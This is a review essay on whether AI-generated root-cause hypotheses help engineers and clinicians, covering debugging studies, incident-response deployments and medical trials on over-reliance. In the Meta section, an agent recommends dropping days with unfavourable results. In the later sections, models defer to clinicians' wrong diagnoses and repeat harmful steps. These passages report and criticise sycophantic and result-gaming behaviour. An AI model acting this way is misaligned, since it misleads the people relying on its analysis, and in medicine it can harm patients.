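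Fourteen students and six professional developers each reviewed six patches, four correct and two incorrect. All six made the originally failing test pass, so that test couldn't reveal the incorrect ones. Each participant saw AutoSD's explanations for three randomly chosen patches. For every patch, they said whether it was correct or that they were unsure.

People took about the same time with and without explanations. They judged seven of the study's 12 patches more accurately with an explanation and two less accurately. Five of those seven were among the six patches for real-world bugs, and the other six patches were for bugs the researchers had created. With two sets of patches and 20 participants, only about five people judged each patch in each condition, so one person's answer could change the accuracy for a patch by about 20 percentage points.

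The effect of the explanations varied by patch. For one incorrect patch, all of AutoSD's hypotheses had failed, and the explanation had started to attribute the failure to the test. Participants disliked this explanation, but those who saw it judged the patch more accurately, perhaps because the reasoning was obviously weak. For another patch, the people who answered wrongly had accepted AutoSD's reasoning without much scrutiny. For a third, the explanation made people more cautious, and they asked for more information. This counted as lower accuracy, but it might be a reasonable reaction at work.

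More than half of the students were satisfied with AutoSD, but only one of the six professionals was. The professionals said they would have to verify the explanations rigorously, and that the text didn't connect the bug to what the software was supposed to do. The study is encouraging for patch review, but it doesn't show that people would find causes more often, since participants were given the faulty code and a suggested repair at the start.

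### Reading the traces of failed AI agents

*XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026) reports the largest gains ("XAI" stands for explainable AI). Joshi ran a GPT-4-based coding agent on programming problems 87 times and collected the 32 runs that failed. He then built a system that categorizes each failure and writes a structured report with a diagram of the agent's steps, an explanation of the cause and recommended fixes.

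Ten developers with up to five years' experience and ten people from product management, design and data annotation each examined three failures. They saw one as a raw trace, one as a trace plus an explanation from a general language model of their choice, and one with the structured report.

| | Raw trace | General model's explanation | Structured report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Technical participants** | | | |
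| Root-cause accuracy | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Time to understand | 8.4 min | 5.2 min | 3.0 min |
| Quality of proposed fix (1–5) | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Confidence (1–7) | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| **Non-technical participants** | | | |
| Root-cause accuracy | 18% | 52% | 76% |
| Time to understand | 12.8 min | 7.1 min | 4.2 min |
| Quality of proposed fix (1–5) | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Confidence (1–7) | 2.1 | 4.2 | 5.6 |

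If these numbers are right, even an ordinary model's explanation makes a big difference, and a non-technical person with a structured report does better than a developer with a raw trace. But the size of the effect is open to doubt. Joshi, the study's only author, was testing his own system. Two independent experts rated the proposed fixes, but the paper doesn't explain who scored the root causes or how. Each person saw only one failure per condition, so marking ten people right or wrong would have produced only multiples of 10%. Figures such as 42% and 89% imply partial credit on an unknown scale.

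The three failures also differed in type and difficulty. Joshi says he randomized the order of the conditions, but he doesn't say whether he rotated the failures among them, as the Stack Overflow experiment did. If the structured report was paired more often with an easy failure, it would look better than it was.

The system's categories also came from the same 32 failures, which gave it an advantage it wouldn't have on new ones. In 18 of the 32, the agent reached its limit on attempts without making progress, and Joshi had deliberately varied that limit, setting it as low as one. Real agents fail in more varied ways. The paper also inconsistently reports the number of planning failures, giving it as one of the 32 in one place and as 43.8% of the failures in another.

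No participant received a deliberately wrong explanation, so the results don't show whether readers would notice a misleading one. The system's automatic classifier put 26 of the 32 failures in the right category, so it would sometimes produce a misleading report. A participant could have scored well just by repeating a correct report. Participants' confidence rose, but Joshi doesn't report it separately for right and wrong answers, and a convincing wrong report might have raised it just as much.

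A second experiment on agent failures had a more careful design but a less useful outcome measure. In *DiLLS* (2026), 12 people who had built multi-agent systems investigated two cases in which Magentic-One, a Microsoft system of five cooperating agents, had given a wrong answer. Each participant had 20 minutes per case, using the raw log for one and a tool that summarizes the log in layers, from the overall plan down to individual operations, for the other. The researchers balanced which cases went with which condition.

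Participants reported an average of 2.25 failures with the raw log and 3.67 with the summaries. Finding more failures in the same time helps someone improve an agent, but it doesn't show that they found the root cause. A long trace can contain many failures that had no effect on the final answer, and a person who listed four of those would score higher than one who found only the mistake that made the answer wrong. Participants also had about 20 minutes to learn the summarizing tool first, so the result may not apply to someone opening it for the first time during an outage.

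In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) asked people whether an explanation matched the trace and covered everything important. The researchers' explanations did better on both counts than those from a model simply told to explain the trace. They aimed to help users understand what an agent had done, and they say that finding failures was not their main purpose. A faithful account of every step could still leave an analyst unsure which step caused the failure.

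### The comparison that is missing

The evidence that generated explanations help people find causes faster is weak. Only Joshi found that people were much faster overall. The time people spend reading and checking an explanation may cancel out the time it saves them. A good summary might still save time on long traces, where there is more time to save than in short programs.

The case for accuracy is better, but it depends on how often the hypotheses are right. Suppose a share q of them are right. Let S₀ be the success rate without help, S₊ the rate with a right hypothesis and S₋ the rate with a wrong one. The average change in success is then:

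Change = q × (S₊ − S₀) − (1 − q) × (S₀ − S₋)

The Stack Overflow experiment gives rough values for the first bracket, with S₀ at 55% and S₊ at 80%. If q is 62.6%, the share of runs that SREGym's best agent got right with realistic noise, wrong hypotheses would have to lower people's success by 42 points, from 55% to 13%, to cancel the benefit. On unfamiliar failures, the same agent was right in only 38.5% of runs without noise, so a drop of 16 points would be enough. These values come from very different tasks, so they are only an illustration. But they suggest that help from a fairly accurate model is probably worthwhile, and that such help could easily do harm on unfamiliar failures.

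None of these experiments measures S₋ for root-cause analysis. Alaboudi and LaToza always included a correct hypothesis. Huang and colleagues' model gave both good and bad advice, but they didn't report success separately for each. Kang and colleagues showed people both correct and incorrect patches, but only asked them to judge the patches, and only a handful of people judged each one.

A better experiment would give working engineers the same telemetry and tools to diagnose failures with known causes. A random half would also get hypotheses from a current model, including wrong ones at their usual rate. The researchers would record how long each engineer took to name the correct cause, and report results separately for right and wrong hypotheses. They should also score the model on its own, to see whether the engineers' checking improves on its answers.

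## What happens when working teams use them?

Engineers who use these tools at work mostly say they save time, especially on unfamiliar systems. Measured results are scarce and don't show a clear benefit.

### Resolution times at Amazon Web Services

*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes adding an agent to the support work of one Amazon Web Services team for 17 weeks. The team's eight engineers ran an online data reporting service and took weekly turns on call. They kept a runbook, a collection of written procedures for handling known problems.

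When a ticket arrived, the agent (running on Claude Sonnet 3.7) searched the runbook and could then look at past tickets and logs. It posted a comment on the ticket that named a root cause, gave its confidence and evidence, and recommended what to do. The comment arrived after a median of 36 seconds and cost about one cent on average. In the second phase, the agent also reviewed each ticket after it closed, compared its first answer with what the engineer had done, and suggested changes to the runbook.

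D'Antonio and Xie report a downward trend in the mean time to resolution. The weekly mean for alarm tickets did fall from 12.9 days in week 3 to 0.7 days in week 8. But week 3 was the worst week of the whole study, and the mean in week 1 had been only 2.7 days. Adding up the weekly figures for each phase gives a different picture:

| | First phase (8 weeks) | Second phase (9 weeks) |
|---|---|---|
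| Tickets from automatic alarms | 68 | 135 |
| Mean days to resolve them | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Tickets from customers | 9 | 20 |
| Mean days to resolve them | 7.8 | 9.6 |
| Changes to the runbook | 28 | 21 |

Both kinds of ticket took slightly longer on average in the second phase, although by then the agent had better tools and a longer runbook to search. This doesn't mean the agent slowed anyone down, because a few long-running tickets can dominate the averages and one incident can open several alarm tickets. In the second phase, one week's alarm tickets accounted for 229 of the 631 days.

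A bigger problem is that the agent commented on every ticket from the first week, and D'Antonio and Xie give no resolution times from before that. Without a baseline, they can't tell whether the agent reduces resolution time, which is the question they set out to answer. They also regret not measuring time to diagnosis, which their ticketing system didn't record.

Suggesting runbook edits doesn't seem to have led engineers to make more of them either, since they made fewer changes in the second phase despite having twice as many tickets. But D'Antonio and Xie point out that busy weeks leave less time for documentation.

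The engineers praised the agent after the first phase and pushed to keep it after the second. It was least useful when the failure was new, which fits the benchmark results on unfamiliar faults. In one incident, a rogue internal library caused a problem that the runbook didn't cover. The agent found a loosely related page about dependency issues, which didn't help much, and the engineer on call solved the problem by intuition.

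Different engineers given the same suggestions tended to resolve incidents in similar ways, which D'Antonio and Xie also count as a strength. This consistency is good if the suggestions are right, but engineers who all followed the same wrong suggestion would be just as consistent.

### Why a fall in resolution time can mislead

Even if the AWS team had recorded earlier resolution times and found a large fall, this wouldn't show that the hypotheses had helped. The fall could also come from a change in the mix of incidents. Suppose a team has ten hard incidents in a quarter that take 10 hours each and ten easy ones that take an hour each, so the mean is 5.5 hours. The next quarter, it adds a sensitive new alert that catches 20 more easy incidents. The mean drops to 3.25 hours, which is 41% lower, although the team still takes as long to resolve each kind of incident.

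The timing of a purchase can also make a tool look more helpful than it is. Teams often buy a new tool after a bad few months, and the following months would probably have been better anyway. They may also hire people, fix a fragile component or make deployments easier to undo around the same time. And a service can recover without anyone having found the cause, as in the invented checkout incident.

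Random assignment would deal with most of this. The AWS agent posted its comments automatically, so the software could have hidden them on a random half of the tickets. Hard incidents, new hires and other improvements would then have affected both halves about equally. The engineers might still have applied lessons from the visible comments to the other tickets, which would make the agent look less useful than it was.

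That experiment would test the agent's whole comment, including the log lines and runbook links it had collected. An engineer might save time because the comment included the right log, even if the proposed cause was useless. To isolate the effect of the proposed cause, the other half of the tickets would need a comment with the same evidence but no proposed cause.

### What six on-call engineers said

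*ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) describes work with an anonymous company on an agent, also called ARGUS, for diagnosing problems in Kubernetes. Kubernetes is software that runs programs across many machines and restarts them when they fail. The agent uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 and can read the system's telemetry but can't change anything. It posts its findings in the chat channel where the engineers already discuss incidents.

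The researchers first tested ARGUS once on each of ten injected faults. They say it named the correct root cause all ten times, although their own scoring gave two diagnoses only partial marks for correctness. The recommended fixes did worse. Seven were fully usable, one was partly usable and two were unusable. One of the unusable fixes was to check Amazon's registry for a missing program image that came from a different registry.

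These results look better than the SREGym scores, but most of the faults were configuration mistakes. The researchers had also given ARGUS runbooks and reports of past incidents, and it found a match in both for nine of the ten faults. A company would have similar documents for its familiar problems but probably not for new ones.

Senja and colleagues then interviewed six engineers from one on-call team at the company and showed them some of the reports. All six said they used the diagnosis to form their first hypothesis, and all six doubted the recommended fixes. One said that without the fixes, "I would fully trust it". A bad fix can make an outage worse, so it is reasonable to be more careful with fixes. But a fix usually depends on the diagnosis, and one of these engineers had seen an incomplete diagnosis in a real incident. ARGUS correctly reported that the system couldn't fetch a program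 image, but it couldn't identify the cause. A cleanup rule in Amazon's cloud, which ARGUS had no access to, had removed the image. The report included no warning that it didn't cover this part of the system.

The engineers estimated that ARGUS saved them 20 to 30 minutes on an unfamiliar messaging system and two to five minutes on routine Kubernetes problems. A newcomer with three months at the company said a report had explained the messaging system well enough to suggest a next step. A senior engineer found that ARGUS added little when the alert was already familiar.

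These savings are the engineers' own estimates, and nobody timed them. The researchers also warn that the engineers may have given answers to please the interviewer, since they were judging a tool developed within their own organization. The interviewer was told to stay neutral, and the engineers did criticize the fixes, the length of the reports and the confidence label, so they weren't simply being polite. Their estimates could still be too generous. Only two of the six engineers reported handling more than five incidents a month.

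ARGUS calculates its confidence label by a fixed rule because language models' estimates of their own confidence are unreliable. The rule uses the share of ARGUS's queries that succeeded and the number of other sources it found. Both of the partly correct diagnoses would get the top label, "Very High", while the three investigations with failed queries would get only "High", although their diagnoses were fully correct. Ten cases are too few to show that the label is useless, but an engineer could easily mistake this measure of how smoothly the search went for the chance that the diagnosis is right. One engineer feared that a confident label early on could "guide the team into the wrong direction".

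Two engineers said a report changed what they did. One skipped the usual Kubernetes check and went straight to Amazon's console. The other could decide, without opening a laptop, whether an alert at night needed attention. Both shortcuts save effort when the report is right, but if it is wrong, the first engineer has skipped a check that might have revealed the mistake, and the second may leave a serious problem until morning.

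### A vendor's survey and the cost of checking

Surveys cover many more people, but in less detail. Splunk, a part of Cisco that sells monitoring software, surveyed 2,050 IT operations and engineering professionals in ten countries. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*, 62% frequently rely on AI agents to work out why their systems broke.

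Help Net Security also reports that more than half can't measure whether the agents are right. This appears to come from Cisco's *Splunk State of Observability 2026* (2026), in which 56% can't measure things like the quality of a language model's responses. That figure covers AI systems in general, so the share who can't check their agents' diagnoses could be higher or lower. Splunk has an interest in the result because it sells tools for monitoring AI.

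Splunk's *State of Observability 2026* (2026) reports that 86% of respondents said AI agents had improved their mean time to detection. However, a team can notice a failure sooner without finding its cause any faster. Many respondents also said that recovery had become faster, but 14% said it had become slower. These are respondents' impressions, and many of them work at organizations that don't measure how well their AI performs.

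One possible reason for slower recovery is what Help Net Security calls the "verification tax", the time engineers spend checking an agent's reasoning before they trust its answer. A simple model shows when this is worth paying. Let T₀ be the time it takes to find the cause without help, c the time it takes to read and check the hypothesis, and q, as before, the chance that it is right. If checking always gives the right verdict, and the engineer starts from scratch after rejecting a wrong hypothesis, then:

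Expected time = c + (1 − q) × T₀

The hypothesis saves time on average if c is less than q × T₀. With q at 60%, an engineer facing an hour-long investigation saves time on average if checking takes less than 36 minutes. For a five-minute problem, the limit is three minutes, and just reading a long report could take that long. This fits what the engineers said about ARGUS, which saved them much more time on unfamiliar systems than on routine alerts.

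AI explanations won't always save time on unfamiliar systems, though, because someone who doesn't know the system will need longer to check the answer. If q also falls to 38.5%, as it did for SREGym's best agent on new kinds of failure, the limit on checking time for the hour-long investigation drops to 23 minutes.

The model also somewhat understates the tool's value, because ruling out a wrong hypothesis can narrow the search, and the evidence in the report may be useful even if the conclusion is wrong. But it ignores the time people lose when they act on a wrong hypothesis they failed to reject. Engineers can always skip the checking, which makes the tool look faster until one of those mistakes causes serious problems.

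### Diagnosing experiments at Meta

Besides outages, failures include A/B experiments whose numbers look wrong. In these experiments, companies show different versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compare the results. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that Meta built to help its staff read and troubleshoot them.

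Their best example involves a metric that was behaving strangely. The agent wrote queries to find out when the inconsistency first appeared, and within ten minutes it found that the system was counting some data twice on days when experiment versions changed. Nobody had written instructions for this kind of problem. Daley and colleagues estimate that the investigation would otherwise have stayed open for a day, though that may include a lot of waiting. They don't report how often the agent's diagnoses are right, so we can't tell from this one success how reliable it is.

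Most people used the agent for simpler tasks. Fetching results made up 45% of requests, diagnostic and health checks 20%, and troubleshooting 7%. Daley and colleagues had expected more demand for automated decisions. They found that diagnosis depends more on knowing where to look, such as which system change would produce a particular pattern, than on clever inference. A few experts used to have most of this knowledge, and now they write it down once for the agent.

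In Meta's agent, the language model chooses which analyses to run and ordinary code does the arithmetic. A structured report goes out only if every table and figure traces back to the output of one of these analyses. When Meta connected the same agent to a question-and-answer forum without these controls, its answers became less accurate, as judged by another language model. Daley and colleagues see this as the clearest evidence that the controls work, but they don't say how large the drop was, and the forum questions may simply have been harder. The controls should prevent invented figures, but a report with accurate numbers can still be wrong about what caused them.

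They also found a less obvious danger. Experimenters want their products to succeed, and in a number of sessions the agent recommended removing days with unfavourable results. One user noted that the results would become statistically significant without a certain date, then asked the agent to look for valid reasons to exclude it. The user had effectively chosen the conclusion and was asking for a root-cause hypothesis to support it. There may really have been a logging fault that day, but a language model can come up with a plausible reason to exclude almost any date.

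Searching now takes so little effort that people can also find false patterns by accident. If someone makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Similarly, an agent that checks hundreds of metrics during an outage investigation will probably find several that changed shortly before the failure but had nothing to do with it. Meta now audits sessions for this kind of search. It allows people to look anywhere when debugging, but wants product launch decisions to use the measures and duration chosen before the experiment began.

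### Live incidents at Anthropic

In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a 2026 talk at the QCon London conference, Alex Palcuie describes using Claude to investigate Claude's own outages. He is a reliability engineer at Anthropic, which makes Claude, so he has unlimited use of the model, colleagues who train it, and an obvious reason to praise it. But he says Claude cannot fix incidents by itself, and points out that his team is still hiring.

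He now turns to Claude before his monitoring dashboards. He considers it superhuman at gathering evidence, because it can query many systems at once and read thousands of log lines without getting bored. On New Year's Eve, for example, one of Anthropic's models began returning server errors. Claude traced them to a fault in the image-processing code and noticed that the failing requests each contained exactly 22 images. About 200 accounts were sending these requests. Claude then found roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same way, most of which had never sent a request, and concluded that this was fraud.

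Palcuie says he would have looked only at the errors and filed a bug for another team. He might have been right about the bug, since the code still failed on those requests. But the fraudulent traffic was the trigger, and finding it let the company act on the accounts as well as the code. In another incident, a colleague who had been on the team for two or three months used Claude to find the file and line where a program was crashing before Palcuie had finished reading two pages of logs.

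Claude does much worse at working out what the evidence means. Palcuie's main example involves a cache that stores the results of processing earlier parts of a conversation, so the model doesn't have to process them again for each new word. If the servers lose this cache, they suddenly have to redo a lot of work. On a graph of this failure, requests roughly double when the errors appear, and both fall together afterwards. Every time he has asked Claude about such a graph, the answer has been that demand rose and the company needs more servers.

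He has corrected this six or seven times. Writing the lesson into Claude's instructions helps with this problem, but he says Claude will still confuse correlation with causation in the "other 99 situations". He thinks a new colleague would immediately believe the capacity explanation, but an experienced engineer has seen the same outage before and knows to check the cache.

The graph fits both explanations, as the slow tax call did in the checkout example. It would be more useful to check whether users were really sending more requests, or whether the cache had stopped working just before the rise. Claude could presumably run those queries, given what it did on New Year's Eve. It seems to settle on an answer before it sees a reason to look further, and the SREGym agents failed in the same way. Palcuie admits that people struggle with this too and tend to blame the most recent deployment.

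He still asks Claude what changed around the start of an incident, but treats its answer as a list of possible causes, even when Claude says it has found the root cause. If the list includes a recent deployment that is easy to undo, he suggests undoing it to see whether the errors stop, though the deployment may not have been the cause even if they do.

Anthropic's *Claude on call*, by an engineer on the team that runs the company's automated software tests, gives a more favourable example. About 44 tests for a new service had stopped running, and Claude found that this happened when someone turned on a new setting that morning. The engineer says this kind of problem used to take an hour. The page also offers a kit for setting up the same system, so its lead example was likely to be a success.

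Palcuie also uses Claude to draft post-incident reviews. It is good at assembling a timeline from chat messages and meeting transcripts, but "really bad at root causes". It tends to name one cause where there were several, and it lacks the system's history, such as why nobody ever tested the backup database. His team tells it to leave a note for a human wherever the draft is uncertain, and the review doesn't become official until someone has resolved every note. This won't catch mistakes that Claude doesn't flag, so he also asks people to read the whole draft before sharing it. He says he has seen unchecked reviews spread through a company until people lost track of what had happened. If people then give those reviews to a model as records of past incidents, the next investigation starts with the wrong history.

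## What does a wrong hypothesis do to the analyst's judgement?

People who see a wrong suggestion do considerably worse than people who see a right one, and in some experiments they do worse than people who see none. Most of these experiments are from medicine, where researchers knew which suggestions were wrong and recorded what people did with them. The engineering experiments described so far didn't test root-cause suggestions this way.

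A doctor reasons from symptoms to a disease she can't see directly, much as an engineer reasons from slow pages to a fault somewhere in the system. Both have incomplete evidence that fits several causes.

The main difference is that an engineer can often run a test at once. Someone who doubts that the new checkout version is at fault can compare the two machines in a minute. Participants in the medical experiments mostly worked from a fixed set of records or, in one trial, with a simulated patient who couldn't have blood tests or scans. Engineers who test a hypothesis before acting on it should therefore suffer less from a wrong one than these results suggest, but those who skip the test are much like the doctors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in medical education, also reports that people defer to a machine more when its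 output is harder to verify. The medical results probably apply best to faults that are slow or risky to test.

### Nurses with misleading predictions

*Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. At Ohio State University, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed 10 past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. A good rating was high for patients heading for an emergency and low for the others.

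According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the screen always showed the patient's details, vital signs and lab results. In three of the four conditions, it also showed an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, annotations marking the data relevant to the patient's condition, or both.

AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), the researchers' own account for a general audience, gives the main result. Participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, but 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

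The drop can exceed 100% because the researchers measured how well people told the emergencies apart from the other patients. Suppose nurses without AI rate the emergencies three points higher on average. A drop of 100% would remove that gap, and a drop of 120% would leave the nurses slightly more worried about the other patients than about the emergencies.

These figures describe the best and worst predictions, so they don't show whether the AI did harm on average, which depends on how often its predictions were that misleading. The harm extended to some patients whom nurses assessed easily without the AI. The algorithm struggled with these patients, and nurses who saw its misleading predictions got them wrong too. In principle, nurses and an algorithm that make different mistakes could correct each other, but here the nurses lost their advantage.

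The nurses were forecasting an emergency, not explaining one, and they saw a percentage, annotations or both, but never a written account of a cause. Adding annotations to a prediction made no significant difference, and annotations alone had an effect similar to that of predictions but weaker. A written hypothesis could have a smaller or larger effect than a percentage, because it gives people more to check but also more to be persuaded by.

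### Physicians given deliberate errors

A smaller trial used written advice from a language model (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). It recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

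Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional reference sources. For a random half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. The trial protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes these errors as subtle but meant to be identifiable by trained doctors.

Physicians given unaltered advice put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 18.3 percentage points (95% interval 10.0 to 26.6). The difference was 14.0 points on a broader score that also covered the evidence for and against each diagnosis and the recommended next steps.

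Both averages for the second group include three cases with sound advice. If the two groups did equally well when the advice was sound, the physicians given flawed advice were right in only about 62% of the cases where the advice was wrong. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

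The trial has no group without AI, so it shows that bad advice is much worse than good advice, but not that bad advice is worse than none. Some of the 18 points may be the lost benefit of a correct answer. The trial also can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken the course. It shows only that 20 hours of training didn't make people immune to bad advice.

Liu and colleagues describe another simulated study, of 223 health professionals, that did have a baseline. Incorrect recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below it. Correct ones reportedly made an accurate decision ten times as probable. That figure is probably an odds ratio, because probability can rise tenfold only if people were right at most 10% of the time at baseline.

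### How often people would have made the same mistake anyway

Someone who submits the same wrong answer as the model may have reached it independently. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) dealt with this problem by running the model even when nobody could see its output.

Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model, using 40 deliberately difficult cases. An assistant built on GPT-4o listened to every conversation. In 140 randomly chosen consultations, the doctor could see its suggested diagnoses, with brief reasons, during the conversation. In the other 120, the doctor could not see them. The doctors had no reference sources and submitted up to three diagnoses for each consultation.

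The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations where doctors could see it. The doctors' first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of these (57%), which is the over-reliance rate as this report defines it. When the suggestion was hidden, it was wrong in 47 consultations, and the doctors' first diagnosis still matched it in 19 (40%). Most of the apparent over-reliance could therefore have been doctors independently making the same mistake as the assistant. The adjusted difference was 17 points, with a 95% interval from −3 to 37, so chance could explain it.

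Some of the shared error probably arose because the cases were hard enough for both the doctor and the assistant to get wrong. The assistant also received only the patient's answers to the doctor's questions, so a doctor who pursued the wrong idea would have given it one-sided evidence, even in the consultations where the assistant was hidden.

The published counts allow a further calculation. When the doctor's first diagnosis and the assistant's suggestion are both correct, they should match. Subtracting these matches from all the correct first diagnoses leaves the cases in which the doctor was right and the assistant wrong:

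| Correct first diagnoses | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion hidden | 47 of 73 (64%) | 14 of 47 (30%) |
| Suggestion visible | 73 of 89 (82%) | 6 of 51 (12%) |

Seeing a correct suggestion was associated with an 18-point gain, and seeing a wrong one with an 18-point loss. The samples are small, and Cusacovich and colleagues didn't report this comparison themselves, but it is the closest evidence here to a direct measurement of how much a language model's wrong suggestions harm people's judgement. The doctors did slightly better overall with visible suggestions because the assistant was right more often than it was wrong. Their first diagnosis was correct in 56% of consultations with visible suggestions and 51% without, a difference that may be due to chance.

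The trial's main result was more favourable. At least one of the submitted diagnoses was correct in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 65% without it, a significant difference. The assistant seems to have helped doctors list the right diagnosis more than it helped them rank it first. That would be more useful to an engineer who tests everything on her list than to one who acts on the top item. Consultations with the assistant took 11% longer. One of the three authors is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

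In an exploratory analysis, the assistant helped most on the hardest cases, while doctors did about 8 points worse with it on the easiest quarter. This resembles the nurses' trouble with easy patients, but it may be an artefact of how Cusacovich and colleagues defined an easy case, as one that unassisted doctors had got right. Each case had only about three unassisted consultations, so a case could look easy because those doctors were lucky, and the assisted doctors would then look worse by comparison.

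### Whether experience protects people

The clearest evidence that experience helps comes from an experiment by Dratsch and others, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, includes this experiment.

| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy with a correct suggestion | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion |
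|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct. With wrong suggestions, the most experienced radiologists were right about twice as often as the others, but their accuracy was still 37 points lower than with correct ones. The study had only 27 people across the three groups, so the size of this advantage is uncertain. It also compared correct suggestions with wrong ones, so it has the same limitation as the trial in Pakistan. Reading an image also resembles root-cause analysis less than diagnosing a patient from a conversation does.

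Liu and colleagues likewise report that juniors and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often. The Ohio State researchers disagree, writing in AI Frontiers that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from the AI's mistakes. But their study had only 12 licensed nurses, and most of the students were undergraduates, so it provides little evidence about people with long experience.

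The family doctors who did worst alone gained the most from the assistant. Scores in the lowest quarter rose by about 35 points, while the best doctors showed no clear gain. This comparison has the same flaw as the one for easy cases, because a doctor who did badly by chance without the assistant would have appeared to improve with it.

Knowing the particular failure may matter more than years of experience. An engineer who has seen Palcuie's cache outage before has a competing hypothesis ready when Claude attributes the outage to a lack of capacity. If nobody on the team has seen the failure before, she may not have a competing hypothesis, and the model is also less likely to be right.

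### Anchoring or automation bias

A doctor who ends up with the model's wrong diagnosis may have anchored on it, or she may have shown automation bias by accepting it without checking for herself. Forming a view before seeing the hypothesis should help with anchoring, but overcoming automation bias requires people to check for themselves even when the machine has given an answer.

None of the experiments above can separate anchoring from automation bias. The nurses saw the prediction and the patient's data together, without first recording their own view. A nurse who lowered her rating from 8 to 4 might have trusted the prediction outright, or she might have started from it and adjusted too little. The Ohio State researchers say their follow-up analyses don't point to a lack of effort or to people consciously handing over the decision. This makes anchoring somewhat more plausible, but it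 doesn't rule out automation bias, which can be unconscious.

In the trial in Pakistan, physicians chose whether to consult ChatGPT, and some may have formed a diagnosis before they did. The paper's title attributes the damage to automation bias, but an equally wrong note from a colleague might have done as much damage. The family doctors watched a list that changed throughout the conversation, so it's unclear whether they had an idea before or after the assistant suggested it. The mammography figures don't show whether the radiologists would also have followed a wrong suggestion from another radiologist.

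Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which people deferred more to an AI's recommendation when they saw it before making their own judgement. This was true of both laypeople and physicians, and physicians deferred especially strongly when a language model's explanation came first. Xu, one of the researchers, calls this a form of automation bias. Anchoring also predicts that the same advice will have more influence when it comes first. The effect of order doesn't settle which bias is responsible, because physicians who judge first have already done the checking that automation bias would lead them to skip.

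A cleaner experiment would independently vary whether participants see the suggestion before or after making their own judgement and whether they believe it came from a machine or a colleague. The results would point to anchoring if the order mattered equally for both sources, and to automation bias if participants followed the machine more than the colleague at the same point in the investigation.

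### When the analyst steers the model

An engineer's guess can also anchor the model. She might open a chat with "I think it's the 14:00 deployment, can you check?", and her guess becomes part of the text the model uses to write its answer. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such a guess changes the output. The study tested models and had no human participants.

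Lopez and colleagues tested eight models, most of them at several reasoning settings, for a total of 21 versions. They used 61 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and ran each case 20 times. Each version first listed possible diagnoses and next steps from the case alone. It then got the same case with a clinician's reasoning and an instruction to do its own analysis. In one condition, the clinician was an expert whose list included the true diagnosis. In the other, which they call adversarial, the clinician had missed the true diagnosis and proposed steps that could delay the right treatment or harm the patient.

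The expert's reasoning raised the share of lists that included the true diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Part of that gain came from repeating the answer, which was in the prompt. The misleading reasoning lowered the share by an average of 5.4 points, and the drop was significant for 14 of the 21 versions. The share fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o but barely fell for Gemini 3 Pro. With GPT-5, more reasoning made the drop smaller, but this wasn't true of every model family.

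The models also repeated the clinician's dangerous suggestions. Independent clinicians had classified each harmful step by the worst harm it could cause. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one run, and the average across all versions was 32%. Most versions repeated these steps inconsistently. When Lopez and colleagues kept only the steps that appeared in more than half of the 20 runs, the average fell to 5%. The same filter kept 73% of the expert's helpful steps.

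In another test, the simulated clinician argued with GPT-4o after it had chosen a diagnosis. GPT-4o switched from a wrong diagnosis to the right one 100% of the time, and from a right diagnosis to a plausible wrong one 97% of the time. Its agreement was therefore almost no evidence that the clinician was right. By Bayes' theorem, it would multiply the odds by only 100/97, or about 1.03.

GPT-5 at its higher reasoning settings switched to the clinician's answer about 27% of the time when the clinician was right and 6% when the clinician was wrong, a ratio of about four. When a model that rarely changes its answer does change it, the analyst has some evidence that the correction was right, but such a model also rejects most good corrections. The newer models in Kim's test varied just as widely in how readily they accepted corrections.

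Adding reasons to a wrong diagnosis raised the rate at which GPT-5, run without extra reasoning, accepted it from 17% to 46%. It lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate from 74% to 43%, perhaps because the reasons gave the model something to criticize.

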